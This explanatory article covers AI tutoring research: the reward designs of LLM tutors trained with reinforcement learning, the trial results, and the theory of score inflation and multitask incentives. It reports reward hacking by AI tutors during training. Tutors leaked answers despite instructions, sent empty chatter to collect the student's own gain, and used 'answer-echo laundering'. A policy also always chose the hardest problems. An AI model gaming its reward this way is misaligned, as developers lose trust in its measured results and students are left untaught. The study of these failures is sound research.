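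Their own trial ran for five months in 2025 at ten high schools in Taipei. Students learned to program in Python from video lectures and practice problems, and all of them could ask a GPT-4o chatbot instructed not to give direct answers. One group got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels. Since both groups had the chatbot, the trial measures the effect of the algorithm's choices and can't show whether the chatbot helped.

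The algorithm's difficulty is that nobody can observe directly how much a student knows. Chung and colleagues represent this hidden knowledge state as the number of serious attempts, E, that she would need to solve a standard problem, so a lower number means more skill. Three quantities describe her in each part of the course. The lowest value that E approaches with practice is c₂, the distance above it at which she starts is c₁, and her learning speed is τ (the Greek letter tau). After she solves a problem of difficulty a, which runs from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard, the estimate becomes

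new E = c₂ + (E − c₂) × e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

A student with c₁ = 4, c₂ = 2 and τ = 0.2 starts out needing about 6 serious attempts. An easy problem would bring that down to 5.1 and a very hard one to 3.7. Harder problems always teach more in this model, an assumption Chung and colleagues built in by hand. They set the model's other details partly from a pilot with 52 students.

The algorithm then compares its estimate with what she does. Students often resubmit code after fixing only a typing error, so a language model counts only the versions that change the logic. Even a skilled student sometimes needs many attempts, so the algorithm treats the count as partly random, using a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts.

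The tutor uses a particle filter, which keeps a list of possible learners, called particles, each with its own c₁, c₂ and τ from earlier data and its own probability of matching the student. After each problem, the filter raises the probability of the learners that were likely to need the number of serious attempts the student made. Suppose two equally probable learners remain, one expected to need three serious attempts on the next problem and the other six. If the student needs three, the Poisson formula gives that count a probability of 0.224 for the first learner and 0.089 for the second, so the probability that she resembles the first rises from 50% to about 72%.

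To choose the next problem, the algorithm simulates 50 possible futures of ten problems for each difficulty level, drawing the student in each future from its list. It adds up the rewards in each future, picks the level with the highest average total, and gives the real student a problem at that level. After she has solved it, the algorithm updates its probabilities and runs the simulations again. In the earlier reinforcement learning notation, T is 10 and γ is 1.

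The reward for each problem is 1 if its difficulty matches the level the researchers considered right for the student's estimated skill, and 0.25 less for every level it is off. A beginner should get easy problems, and a student who has covered 80% of the distance to her lowest E should get very hard ones. The exam at the end of the course does not affect the reward.

Chung and colleagues could have rewarded estimated mastery itself, but they thought this would overlook whether students stayed engaged. Harder problems always teach more in their model, so this reward would also have favored the absurd strategy of giving a complete beginner only very hard problems.

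Rewarding suitable difficulty only partly avoids this. When the researchers trained a neural network on the same reward using another common method, it learned to choose the hardest level every time, and they had to strengthen the penalty for starting too hard. The formulas suggest why. For the student above, always choosing the hardest level reduces the reward by 0.75 on the first problem, 0.5 on the second and nothing after that, because in the model two very hard problems are enough to make her ready for more. Over fifteen problems, the total before penalties is 13.75 out of a possible 15. A real beginner might have given up before finishing them. When a reward is calculated from estimated knowledge, a policy can score well by exploiting wrong assumptions behind the estimate.

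The planning may matter less than its complexity suggests. In simulations, looking only one problem ahead earned an average reward of 0.931 per problem, compared with 0.942 for the full algorithm and 0.578 for the fixed order. But these simulations relied on the same hand-built model, so they show how well each method satisfies the reward. Only the trial could show the effect on learning.

### What happened on the Python exam

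Students took the final exam on paper, without devices. Those whose problems the algorithm had chosen scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28.

This result covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. As planned in advance, Chung and colleagues excluded 94 who didn't take the exam and 29 flagged for cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students, for whom it is fair to expect a smaller effect because their course was shorter and the algorithm started a month late. Including them lowers the overall estimate to about 0.12, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level, so the finding depends on a choice that reasonable researchers could have made differently. The two groups lost students at almost the same rate, which makes it less likely that dropouts explain the result.

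The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching style. Some students got a version that asked them to explain their reasoning, some got structured repetition, and others got a friendly "learning buddy". Exam scores did not differ significantly between the styles. In this course, the choice of problems seems to have mattered more than the chatbot's teaching style.

Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The evidence that the two groups differ is only suggestive (p = 0.066).

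Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group worked longer on them. According to The Hechinger Report, students in that group spent about an hour on each part of the course, compared with half an hour or less in the other group. In a statistical analysis by Chung and colleagues, the extra time and attempts accounted for nearly the whole gain. They caution that students weren't randomly assigned to work longer, so something else may have raised both effort and scores. If the analysis is right, the algorithm helped mainly by getting students to practise about twice as long. The paper describes the gain as requiring no extra instruction time, which is true of the lectures, but students spent more of their own time practising.

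Harder problems are another possible explanation, because the adaptive group received them more often. Chung and colleagues argue against this with data from 28 pilot students who got problems of random difficulty. They found no significant effect of difficulty on exam scores, but the estimate was 0.417 standard deviations per level, with a standard error of 0.358, which is far too imprecise to exclude an effect of 0.15. Their somewhat better evidence is that harder problems in the pilot seemed to help students who already knew Python, whereas beginners gained most in the main trial. A further trial could settle the question by giving one group a harder fixed sequence.

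Time spent practising is still not a good reward. It correlated with learning in a course where students had to solve each problem before moving on, but a tutor rewarded for each minute of practice could keep a student busy with slow explanations and needless steps.

### "Six to nine months of schooling"

Chung and colleagues write that their result is equivalent to as much as six to nine months of additional schooling "by some estimates". They use a World Bank framework in which students in countries with strong schools improve by about 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations in a year. Dividing their result of 0.15 standard deviations by those figures gives half to three-quarters of a year.

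Some claims about AI tutors express learning gains as years of schooling. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces these claims to a World Bank estimate that a school year in low- and middle-income countries raises literacy by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. One claim concerns Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in Ghana used over WhatsApp. After eight months, students with Rori had gained 5.13 points on a 35-question test and students without it had gained 2.12, a difference that supposedly equalled an extra year of learning. A quarter of the 637 students had dropped out of the study by then.

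A year of school raises literacy scores only slightly because students can already read and their scores vary widely. A Python course can raise scores on a final Python exam much more easily. Someone who starts out knowing no Python and can write working programs five months later has almost certainly improved by several times 0.15 standard deviations. By the same conversion, the ordinary course, without the algorithm, would equal years of schooling. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

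Kraft's benchmarks for trials in schools are a better guide. An effect of 0.15 lies between his median of 0.10 and his threshold of 0.20 for a large effect. That is a respectable result for changing only the choice of problems, even allowing for the exam having been written for the course.

### Students who hardly use the tutor

The students in Taipei had volunteered for a course that could help their university applications. Most schools will have less eager users. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 elementary-school pupils in two American districts. Schools set aside two half-hour sessions a week. Among pupils working on their own, only 60.7% used the tutor at all in one district, where average use was about two minutes a week. In the other, 53.3% used it, and the average was about five minutes. Those who used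 it tended to be the stronger students.

Other pupils sat with a person whose job was to encourage them and fix technical problems rather than teach reading. They read 71% more stories on the platform in one district and 80% more in the other, but their reading scores did not improve. Even with this help, they used the tutor for far less than the 30 minutes a week at which its provider says benefits usually begin.

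Oreopoulos and Low reached a similar view of Khanmigo after a trial that ran for two school years in Hamilton County, according to LA School Report. When students wrote to the tutor at all, they mostly typed bare answers or clicked on suggested messages. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is getting students to use Khanmigo.

Satisfaction matters because a student who can't stand her tutor will stop using it, and then she learns nothing from it, however good its questions are. Developers should therefore track whether students come back, but a large percentage increase in use can still amount to only one extra minute a week.

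A reward calculated from conversations with the tutor also leaves out students who never talk to it, much as a class's average post-test score leaves out students who quit before the test. The remedy is to count every student who was offered the tutor and to test them all later without help.

Exam scores would be a slow and noisy training signal. A student in Taipei worked through roughly 150 problems, and her single exam score can't show which of the tutor's choices helped. So developers will keep using quicker measures, such as whether a student gets the next problem right, to adjust a tutor from day to day. They can check such a measure by giving some classes the adjusted tutor and others the old one, then testing everyone a month later. If the quick measure has improved but the later scores have not, they can drop it.

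## Teaching and telling: how the reward separates them

The quickest way to get a correct answer from a student is to tell her what it is. Telling means giving the student the solution, or so much of it that she has nothing left to work out. A tutor that writes "x = 4" to a student solving 5x − 3 = 2x + 9 has told her the answer. A tutor that writes "this gives 3x = 12, so what is 12 divided by 3?" has also told her, even though its message is a question.

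A tutor that never told anyone anything would also teach badly. Deciding how much to tell is the assistance dilemma, and Koedinger and Aleven left the right balance as an open question. Giving information saves time and prevents errors, while withholding it makes the student produce the steps herself. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes this as a central issue in the "education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and discovery. It takes neither side, because the right amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows. The student who got 12/7 may only need to look again at the sign of 2x, while a classmate who has never seen x on both sides of an equation may need to watch someone solve one.

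Telling alone can fail badly with people. VanLehn (2007) cites a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which young children learned to assemble a puzzle. Children gained most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Only three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous", but a developer could easily train an AI tutor to teach thousands of students this way.

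### Rewarding the student's next answer

A correct reply is the most immediate sign that a tutor's message has worked. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, made it half of their training signal. They started from MathDial, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers tutored GPT-3.5, which played a student who had got a mathematics problem wrong. At each point in a conversation they collected several possible next messages: the worker's own, one from GPT-4o and one each from two smaller models. They scored each message with the formula

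s = λy + (1 − λ)r

Here y is the probability that the student's next reply will be correct, as estimated by a separate model, and r is a mark for teaching quality. GPT-4o gives the mark on a scale of 1 to 10, using criteria such as whether the message identifies the mistake and withholds the final answer. The researchers rescale this mark to run from 0 to 1. The weight λ is normally 0.5, so the two parts count equally.

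Pairs of messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1 were used for training with direct preference optimization. This method makes the higher-scoring message in each pair more probable relative to the lower-scoring one.

In one of the problems, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. The student has worked out that a dozen brings in $60, but thinks all of it is profit. Scarlatos and colleagues compare three possible replies, and the last column applies their formula with λ = 0.5:

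| Tutor's next message | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Teaching mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker: the strawberries cost money, so try again | 0.33 | 4 | about 0.35 |
| GPT-4o: half a dozen costs $25, so the profit on it is $5; now find the total | 0.59 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Trained tutor: to find the cost of half a dozen, what is $50 divided by 2? | 0.84 | 10 | 0.92 |

The trained tutor gives away less than GPT-4o, but it still tells the student that the cost of the strawberries matters, which she had missed, and how to calculate it. She only has to divide 50 by 2. Because y depends only on the student's next reply, a tutor can usually raise it by asking an easier question.

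Scarlatos and colleagues say their tutor improved its predicted results mainly by posing concrete, feasible tasks, most of which took more than simple arithmetic. The teaching mark is supposed to discourage questions that are too easy. It didn't help in the strawberry example, because GPT-4o gave full marks both to the trained tutor's question and to a message GPT-4o had written itself, which solved half the problem.

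In the test conversations, the predicted chance that a message would lead to a correct reply averaged 0.65 for the trained tutor, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the crowd workers. The trained tutor's teaching marks were almost as high as GPT-4o's. However, the same model produced both these predictions and the training scores, so the tutor may have learned partly what raises that model's predictions. Two university students ranked messages at 50 points in the conversations and on average preferred the trained tutor's, but their rankings barely agreed with each other. Scarlatos and colleagues name the absence of real students as their study's most significant limitation.

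### Rewarding success on the same problem

A reward for the next reply still covers only one step. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore gave their tutor, now known as TutorRL, a single reward at the end of a conversation of up to 16 messages. The tutor talked with a simulated student, played by the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve about a quarter of the problems alone.

After the conversation, the simulated student attempts the same problem eight times with the whole conversation in front of it. The share of correct attempts is r_sol. Another language model then judges the conversation, once for whether the tutor leaked the answer and once for its manner, such as whether it talked too much. The judge does this twice, and r_ped is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 if any is not. The reward is

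r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ

In this formula, λ is the size of a penalty. A conversation the judge accepts earns r_sol, and one it rejects earns r_sol − λ.

The two terms conflict because the simulated student still has the tutor's words during the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student is right all eight times after being told the answer, and five times out of eight (0.625) after a good lesson. With no penalty, telling earns 1 and teaching earns 0.625. With λ = 0.75, telling earns 0.25, so teaching is the better policy. For teaching to earn more, the penalty would have to be above 0.375 if the judge caught every leak, or above 0.75 if it caught only half.

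A large penalty causes a different problem by discouraging useful hints. Suppose a hint would raise the student's success rate from 0.25 to 0.625, but the judge has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a leak. Giving the hint adds 0.375 to the expected reward and subtracts 0.2λ, so once λ is above 1.875, the tutor gets more reward by withholding it. A suitable λ depends on how much telling helps the student and how often the judge is wrong, and developers have to look for it by trial and error.

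Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with six penalties and tested them on 500 new problems:

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success, in percentage points | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer, even though its standing instructions forbade it to reveal the answer at any point. The figures don't change smoothly with λ, so a small difference between two rows means little, but the overall direction is clear. When the researchers removed the student's success from the reward and kept only the judge, the tutor learned to withhold answers but not to help. Leaks fell to 3.4%, but the student's success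 rose by just 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor.

They also tried a harsher rule, under which a rejected conversation earns −λ no matter how well the student does afterwards. With λ = 1, this reduced leaks from 18.4% to 5.3% but roughly halved the rise in success, to 12.6 points.

The judge's instructions don't include checking whether what the tutor says is true. In a conversation that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as a good example, the tutor teaches a wrong answer. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The number entered was therefore 81, and the right key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor leads the student to the answer 81, stating it along the way while claiming not to give it away, and congratulates the student on finding it. The student's final attempts would presumably fail and lower r_sol,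 but the judge could still approve of the tutoring.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues, two of whom had worked on TutorRL, changed the test in their training method, EDUARDO. After the conversation, the simulated student gets a different problem with the same structure as the one it practised, which tests near transfer.

In one practice problem, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student must find m² − 2m + 1. The equation gives m² − 2m = 7, so the answer is 8, and the student doesn't need to solve for m. Remembering that answer doesn't help with the test problem, where r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student must find r² − 5r + 10. The same reasoning gives 4 + 10 = 14.

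The researchers built 8,671 such pairs by having Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite existing problems with new numbers or a new story. Gemini then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the problem only if the two answers matched. Before any tutoring, the simulated student (again Llama 3.1 8B) attempted each test problem 16 times. It solved the one about r in 6 of 16 attempts, a pre-test score of 0.375. The tutor can't lower this score to inflate the gain, because it is measured before the conversation starts.

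The second change hides the tutor's side of the conversation. When the student attempts the test problem, again 16 times, it sees its own earlier messages, but a placeholder replaces each of the tutor's. If the tutor writes out the whole solution and the student replies only "thanks", the student has nothing useful to refer to during the test. The tutor therefore has to get the student to write down reasoning that will also work on the new problem. VanLehn cites some evidence for this from people, a 2001 study of college students learning about the heart with a tutor, in which students who took more part in the conversation tended to score higher afterwards.

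### The two gates

Macina and colleagues add two pass-or-fail conditions, which they call gates. A language model judges each one three times and the majority decides. Leaving aside the length of the tutor's messages, the reward R is

R = Δ, if the conversation passes both gates

R = −0.2, if it fails either gate

where Δ is the simulated student's normalized gain from the pre-test to the test with the tutor's words hidden.

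A tutor fails the no-handover gate if it states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the complete path and leaves only arithmetic. Phrasing a hint as a question makes no difference, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x. The tutor may name the method once the student has made an attempt, and it may demonstrate the idea on a different example at any time. So it could suggest subtracting 2x from both sides to the student who has already arrived at 12/7, but not to a classmate who has only written "how do I do this?"

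The correctness gate fails a tutor that makes a mathematical error, confirms a wrong step, or lets a student's mistake stand until the end, so the conversation about the calculator would fail. It also fails a tutor that never engages with the problem, or that asks the student to repeat what it has just said. The last two rules match tricks that appeared during development. Some tutors sent empty chatter and were rewarded for the gain the student made by itself. Others told the student the answer and had the student repeat it, which put the answer into the only messages kept for the test. Macina and colleagues call this second trick "answer-echo laundering".

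Take two conversations about m. In the first, the tutor explains that m² − 2m equals 7 and that the answer is therefore 8, and the student writes the explanation out again in its own message. In the second, the tutor asks what the equation says about m, and after a false start the student arrives at the same reasoning and writes it down. The student's notes now contain much the same lines in both cases. Suppose that in each case it solves the problem about r in 11 of 16 attempts, or 0.6875. The gain is

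Δ = (0.6875 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.5

The first conversation fails the no-handover gate and earns −0.2, while the second passes both gates and earns 0.5. Without the gates, both would earn 0.5.

With TutorRL, the penalty had to outweigh the benefit that telling brought at the test. Here telling brings no more benefit than good teaching does, so Macina and colleagues could use a penalty of −0.2 for tutors of four different sizes without adjusting it. The penalty is rather mild for a tutor that confuses the student badly. If the student's score falls by 0.3, the tutor earns −0.3 if it passes the gates, but only −0.2 if it also gives the answer away.

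### Counting the tutor's words

The full reward also discourages long messages, since students have to read them and someone has to pay for them. It multiplies positive gains by an efficiency factor f between 0 and 1:

R = f × Δ, if the conversation passes both gates and Δ is above 0

R = Δ, if it passes both gates and Δ is 0 or below

R = −0.2, if it fails either gate

Each message has a budget of 150 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A message within the budget has a factor of 1. For a longer message of t tokens, the factor is

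1 / (1 + ((t − 150) / 150)²)

so a message of 300 tokens has a factor of 0.5. The factor for the whole conversation is an average in which each message counts in proportion to its length. The tutor also reasons privately before it writes, and the same formula applies to that reasoning with a budget of 512 tokens. Multiplying the two averages gives f.

Suppose the tutor in the second conversation wrote messages of 40, 60, 50 and 300 tokens and kept its private reasoning within budget. Then

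f = (150 × 1 + 300 × 0.5) / 450 = 0.67

and the reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. The first conversation still earns −0.2, however brief the tutor was. An ordinary average over the four messages would have given 0.875, and a tutor could have pushed that higher by surrounding a lecture with short filler. Brevity alone earns nothing, because the factor only multiplies a gain that the student has made.

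### What happened without the gates

Macina and colleagues tested what each part of the reward contributes by retraining the tutor with one part removed, a method called ablation. They used their smallest model, which has about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model), and tested every version on 494 new problems under the same conditions. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model scored the tutor's message higher than the one a human teacher wrote at the same point in a MathDial conversation.

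| Version of the reward | Gain on the new problem | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the practised problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words visible at the test | +0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, and the simulated student gained about as much. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains overlap almost completely, at 0.21 to 0.29 with the gates and 0.20 to 0.27 without them. The intervals for how often the tutor handed over the solution are far apart, at 27% to 35% with the gates and 57% to 65% without them.

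Macina and colleagues found that testing a student on an unseen problem is not enough to stop an AI tutor from telling the student answers, even though the student has no answer to that problem to copy. They conclude that a reward for learning gain does not by itself separate teaching from telling.

For each problem, the tutor holds 16 conversations. Training makes the tutor's messages from conversations with above-average rewards for the group more probable, and those from conversations with below-average rewards less probable. Suppose the tutor tells the answer in ten conversations and teaches in the other six, and all 16 produce a gain of 0.5. Without the gates, every conversation's reward equals the average, so training doesn't change how often the tutor tells. With the gates, the telling conversations receive −0.2 and the teaching conversations receive 0.5. The average is about 0.06,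 so training makes telling less probable and teaching more probable.

This explains why telling persists, but it doesn't show whether training without the gates made the tutor tell more. The untrained model handed over the solution in only 17% of conversations, but 70% of its messages reached the student empty because its private reasoning had used up the space, and an empty message can't reveal the solution. The 13% in the last row of the table has the same problem, because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty and 40% of its conversations broke off early.

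The row for the practised problem is more informative because the tutor still told more often than under the complete reward, even though its words were hidden and the gates were in place. When the test repeats the practised problem, getting the answer into the student's own notes by any means adds a lot to the reward, so the tutor gains more from each leak that the judge misses.

The preferences in the last column suggest that the gates also improved the tutor's messages, but a second set of conversations, from the British learning platform Eedi, gives less support for this. In that set, the scoring model rated the version without gates above the human teacher 74% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the complete version.

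Macina and colleagues trained each version once, at one model size and from one random starting point (seed). The confidence intervals reflect the choice of test problems but not chance variation between training runs, which the uneven results for TutorRL's penalties suggest can matter. A jump from 31% to 61% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences in the table might be.

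### How much telling remains

Even with the gates, the smallest tutor trained on the complete reward handed over the solution in 31% of conversations, compared with 5% to 7% for two of Google's Gemini models that were only prompted. The judge may miss many cases. If a weak tutor gains 0.1 on average by teaching and 0.5 by telling, telling remains the better policy unless the judge catches it more than 57% of the time. Or the two judges may have classified handovers differently, since a different model counted them in the final evaluation.

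The larger tutors differed in how often they gave away the solution before training. A model with 14 billion parameters did so in 98% of conversations, and training with the gates reduced this to 32%. The largest model, with 27 billion, did so in 9% of conversations both before and after training.

These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones for TutorRL because the judges applied different standards. The original judge allowed a tutor to clarify a good deal as long as the student stayed involved, while the newer one fails a tutor for naming the method too early. Most of the penalized versions of TutorRL leaked the solution in 5% to 25% of conversations by the original judge's standards, but when Macina and colleagues ran a TutorRL model through their own conversations, it did so in 83% of them. A company that reports a low rate of leaked answers should therefore also publish the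 judge's instructions.

### Asking for reasons

The reward does not specify any teaching techniques, but training changed which ones the tutor used. Macina and colleagues used a language model to sort the largest tutor's messages from before and after training into 13 kinds of move. The messages came from 100 conversations with a simulated student that was not used in training.

| Kind of move | Before training | After training |
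|---|---|---|
| Asking a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |

In one conversation, the student has to say which of two sequences is arithmetic. Katie's sequence adds 2 each time, and Tom's doubles. The untrained model explains the difference itself and tells the student which option to click. The trained tutor asks what the key difference is, and the student answers that Katie's is arithmetic because it adds and Tom's is geometric because it multiplies.

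The decline in explaining and supplying answers is expected, because the gates penalize much of both. But the tutor could have turned to analogies or to breaking the problem into smaller parts, and Macina and colleagues find it noteworthy that it asked for reasons so much more. They attribute this to the tutor's words being hidden at the test. If only the student's messages remain, the tutor benefits from getting the student to write out its reasoning, and asking "why?" is an easy way to do that.

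The tutor had some help finding this technique. Its instructions during training said that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words, which comes close to recommending that it ask for reasons. The researchers counted these moves only for the complete reward, so it's unclear how much of the increase comes from the hidden words and how much from the gates. An ablation that counted them for every version of the reward would show how much each contributes.

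### Whether people would gain equally from both

The equal gains with and without the gates may have more to do with the simulated student than with learning. Llama's parameters stay fixed, and it "learns" only in that the text in its context changes its next answer. A line of algebra in its notes helps it just as much whether it copied the line or worked it out, whereas a person who copies a line may forget it within an hour. In the Turkish trial, students who had practised with a chatbot that gave answers did worse on the exam than those whose chatbot gave hints. A reward based on those exam scores would have favoured hints even without a gate.

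However, training on people's scores is hardly practical. A typical EDUARDO run uses about 25,600 conversations, each followed by 16 attempts at the same new problem, and a person can't attempt a problem 16 times as if she had never seen it. The gates therefore stand in for a drawback that telling probably has for people but does not have for Llama.

Macina and colleagues took the rule against telling from earlier research on learning, not from anything the training measured. The rule is reasonable, but it settles part of the assistance dilemma in advance and in the same way for every student. No trial has yet tested the tutor with human learners, and it was trained only in mathematics, where a judge can usually identify the exact solution. In an essay or a history lesson, it's much harder to tell when a tutor has handed over the answer. Even in algebra, a beginner who has never seen x on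 both sides of an equation might learn most from a complete worked solution, but the gate allows the tutor to show her one only for a different equation.

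## Teaching and teaching to the test

A tutor can raise a student's score without giving her the answers or teaching her much algebra. Suppose every equation on her test looks like 5x − 3 = 2x + 9, with a number subtracted on the left and another added on the right. The tutor could teach her a recipe: add the two numbers without an x, ignoring the minus sign, then subtract the smaller coefficient of x from the larger, and divide the first result by the second. That gives the correct answer, 12 / 3 = 4. The recipe also works on 7x − 4 = 3x + 8, where 12 / 4 = 3, so she would pass a near-transfer test like the one in EDUARDO's reward. On 5x + 3 = 2x + 9, however, the recipe still gives 4, but the correct answer is 2.

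Teaching to the test means raising the score on a particular test without raising the knowledge it is meant to measure. This results in score inflation, which Tes, a British magazine for teachers, describes as gains in test scores without matching gains in learning. Tes dates the first empirical study of score inflation to 1991.

### How scores become inflated

Daniel Koretz, the Harvard testing researcher who wrote that study, compares a test to a political poll in Education Week (2008). A pollster can learn much about millions of voters from a thousand of them, as long as nobody treats those thousand differently. If a party found out their names and canvassed only them, it would change the poll result but not the election result. A test likewise samples a small part of a large subject, and the sample becomes misleading once teachers have a strong reason to concentrate on it.

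Suppose an algebra course covers 40 skills and the exam tests 10 of them. A student who has mastered half of the tested skills and half of the untested ones scores 50%, which is a fair estimate of what she knows. If her teacher then spends a month teaching her the five tested skills she lacks, and she forgets five untested ones in the meantime, her score rises to 100% even though she still knows 20 of the 40 skills.

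Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that aligning a test with the curriculum, so that every question covers something students are supposed to learn, isn't enough to prevent score inflation, though many officials think it is. In the example, all ten tested skills belong in the course, but the score is still inflated because the course also includes thirty skills that aren't tested.

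In Kentucky, a program that rewarded teachers for results raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations but had much smaller effects on another test, according to research by Koretz that Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) cite in *Teacher Incentives*. Such a gap may reflect inflated scores or differences between the tests. In 2008, Education Week discussed the policy analyst Kevin Carey's argument that such gaps arise because state and national tests are built on different standards. If the second test covers material that the state never asked schools to teach, a small gain on it is not evidence of inflation. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing the content of the tests.

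The education researcher Richard Phelps rejects the idea that high stakes cause score inflation. In the 1980s a doctor named John Cannell found that every American state using certain national tests claimed to be above the national average. Cannell blamed cheating and lax security, and Phelps points out that those tests had no stakes. Koretz defines stakes more broadly, and told Tes that a test becomes high-stakes once teachers believe that scores are what will matter for them, even without bonuses or threats to their jobs. By that definition, Cannell's tests may have had stakes. An AI tutor in training is a simpler case, because only the reward determines which of its messages become more likely.

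### Four ways to raise a score

A teacher who knows what is on the test can respond in several ways:

| Response | Example in algebra | What the higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate reallocation | Spending less time on ruling neat graphs and more on equations, because equations matter more | Students know more of what matters |
| Narrowing to tested items | Dropping word problems because the exam never includes them | Students know more of the sample and less of the rest |
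| Coaching on incidental features | Teaching the add-subtract-divide recipe, or that the answer is always a whole number | Students know more about the test |
| Cheating | Giving out the answers beforehand | Nothing |

Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools* lists evidence for the last three, and for schools manipulating which pupils take the test. Glewwe and colleagues cite an estimate that 4 to 5% of elementary-school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat. They also cite a study of Virginia, where school districts served higher-calorie lunches on the days of important tests, which is hardly cheating but taught the pupils nothing.

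Reallocation and narrowing can look identical in the classroom, since in both the teacher spends more time on one topic and less on another. Koretz distinguishes them by whether the neglected material matters for the conclusions people will draw from the score. Word problems, for example, matter if a school takes a high mark to mean that a student can use algebra, but not if it takes the mark to mean only that she can solve linear equations.

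Even coaching with past exam papers can be harmless. A student who has never seen the exam may misread the instructions or run out of time, so her first score is too low. Practising on one or two past papers helps her avoid those mistakes and makes her score more accurate. After thirty papers, she may have noticed that question 7 always asks for the line through two points, and have stopped reading it. Her teacher can check whether she understands the problem by posing it in an unfamiliar form, such as a taxi fare with a fixed charge and a price per mile.

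Driving instructors openly teach to the test, and few people mind. The examiner watches the learner drive in real traffic, so preparing for the test mostly means learning to drive. But an instructor who teaches her to park by turning the wheel when a certain lamp post reaches the rear window is coaching her on an incidental feature of one street. An instructor who skips night driving because the test is never held at night has narrowed the lessons, even though every skill he taught is useful.

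A teacher who drills all 144 times-table products, from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12, before a test of twenty has taught the whole subject by rote, and the score is not inflated. Drilling only the twenty that appeared last year would inflate it. Even after the full drill, the score could mislead someone who took it as evidence that a child understands multiplication, because a child can recite 7 × 8 = 56 without seeing that it gives the number of chairs in seven rows of eight. The same lesson can be good teaching for one purpose and teaching to the test for another, so a developer who trains a tutor on a score needs to say what the score is supposed to show.

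### The multitask argument

Teachers might respond to a bonus for scores simply by working harder at everything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain when they won't. Their model applies to any worker with several duties. For a teacher it needs five premises:

1. The job has more than one part. An algebra teacher has to teach students to set up equations, as in the choice between phone plans, and to solve them.
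2. The employer can measure only some of it. Here the exam gives students equations that are ready to solve.
3. The parts compete for the same effort. An hour on one is an hour less for the other, and the teacher doesn't mind which she teaches.
4. She will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it as her employer asks.
5. The unmeasured part is essential, so that the measured part is worth nothing without it.

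It follows that the employer should pay a flat wage and no bonus at all.

Suppose each hour spent on a skill adds 10 percentage points to a student's chance of using it correctly, starting from zero. To solve a phone-plan problem she has to set up the equation and then solve it, so the two chances multiply. The teacher will work eight hours for a flat wage, and a bonus for exam scores would persuade her to work ten:

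| Pay | Hours on setting up | Hours on solving | Exam score | Phone-plan problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 4 | 4 | 40% | 16% |
| Bonus for exam scores | 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% |

The employer sees a teacher working harder and a perfect exam score, but the students can no longer do anything useful with algebra. Even a tiny bonus can cause this shift, because the teacher had no preference between the two tasks. Making the exam more accurate doesn't help, because the problem is what the exam leaves out.

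The third premise is the most doubtful, because practice at one skill often helps with another. Suppose each hour on solving equations also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of setting them up correctly. Under the flat wage, students would then set up 60% of problems correctly and solve 40% of the resulting equations, for 24% overall. With the bonus, they would set up 50% correctly and solve all of those, for 50% overall, so the bonus is worth having.

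Holmstrom and Milgrom give a general formula for cases in between. For a teacher who doesn't mind an uncertain income, it reduces to

best bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × k

where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the tested skill, B₂ is the value of a little more on the untested one, and k is how much untested effort each extra unit of tested effort displaces. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 5 and k is 0.4, the best rate is 1. At k = 0.6 it is zero. If work on the tested skill makes work on the other easier, k is negative, and at −0.2 the best rate rises to 4. Much of the disagreement over rewarding teachers for scores is really about the size of k.

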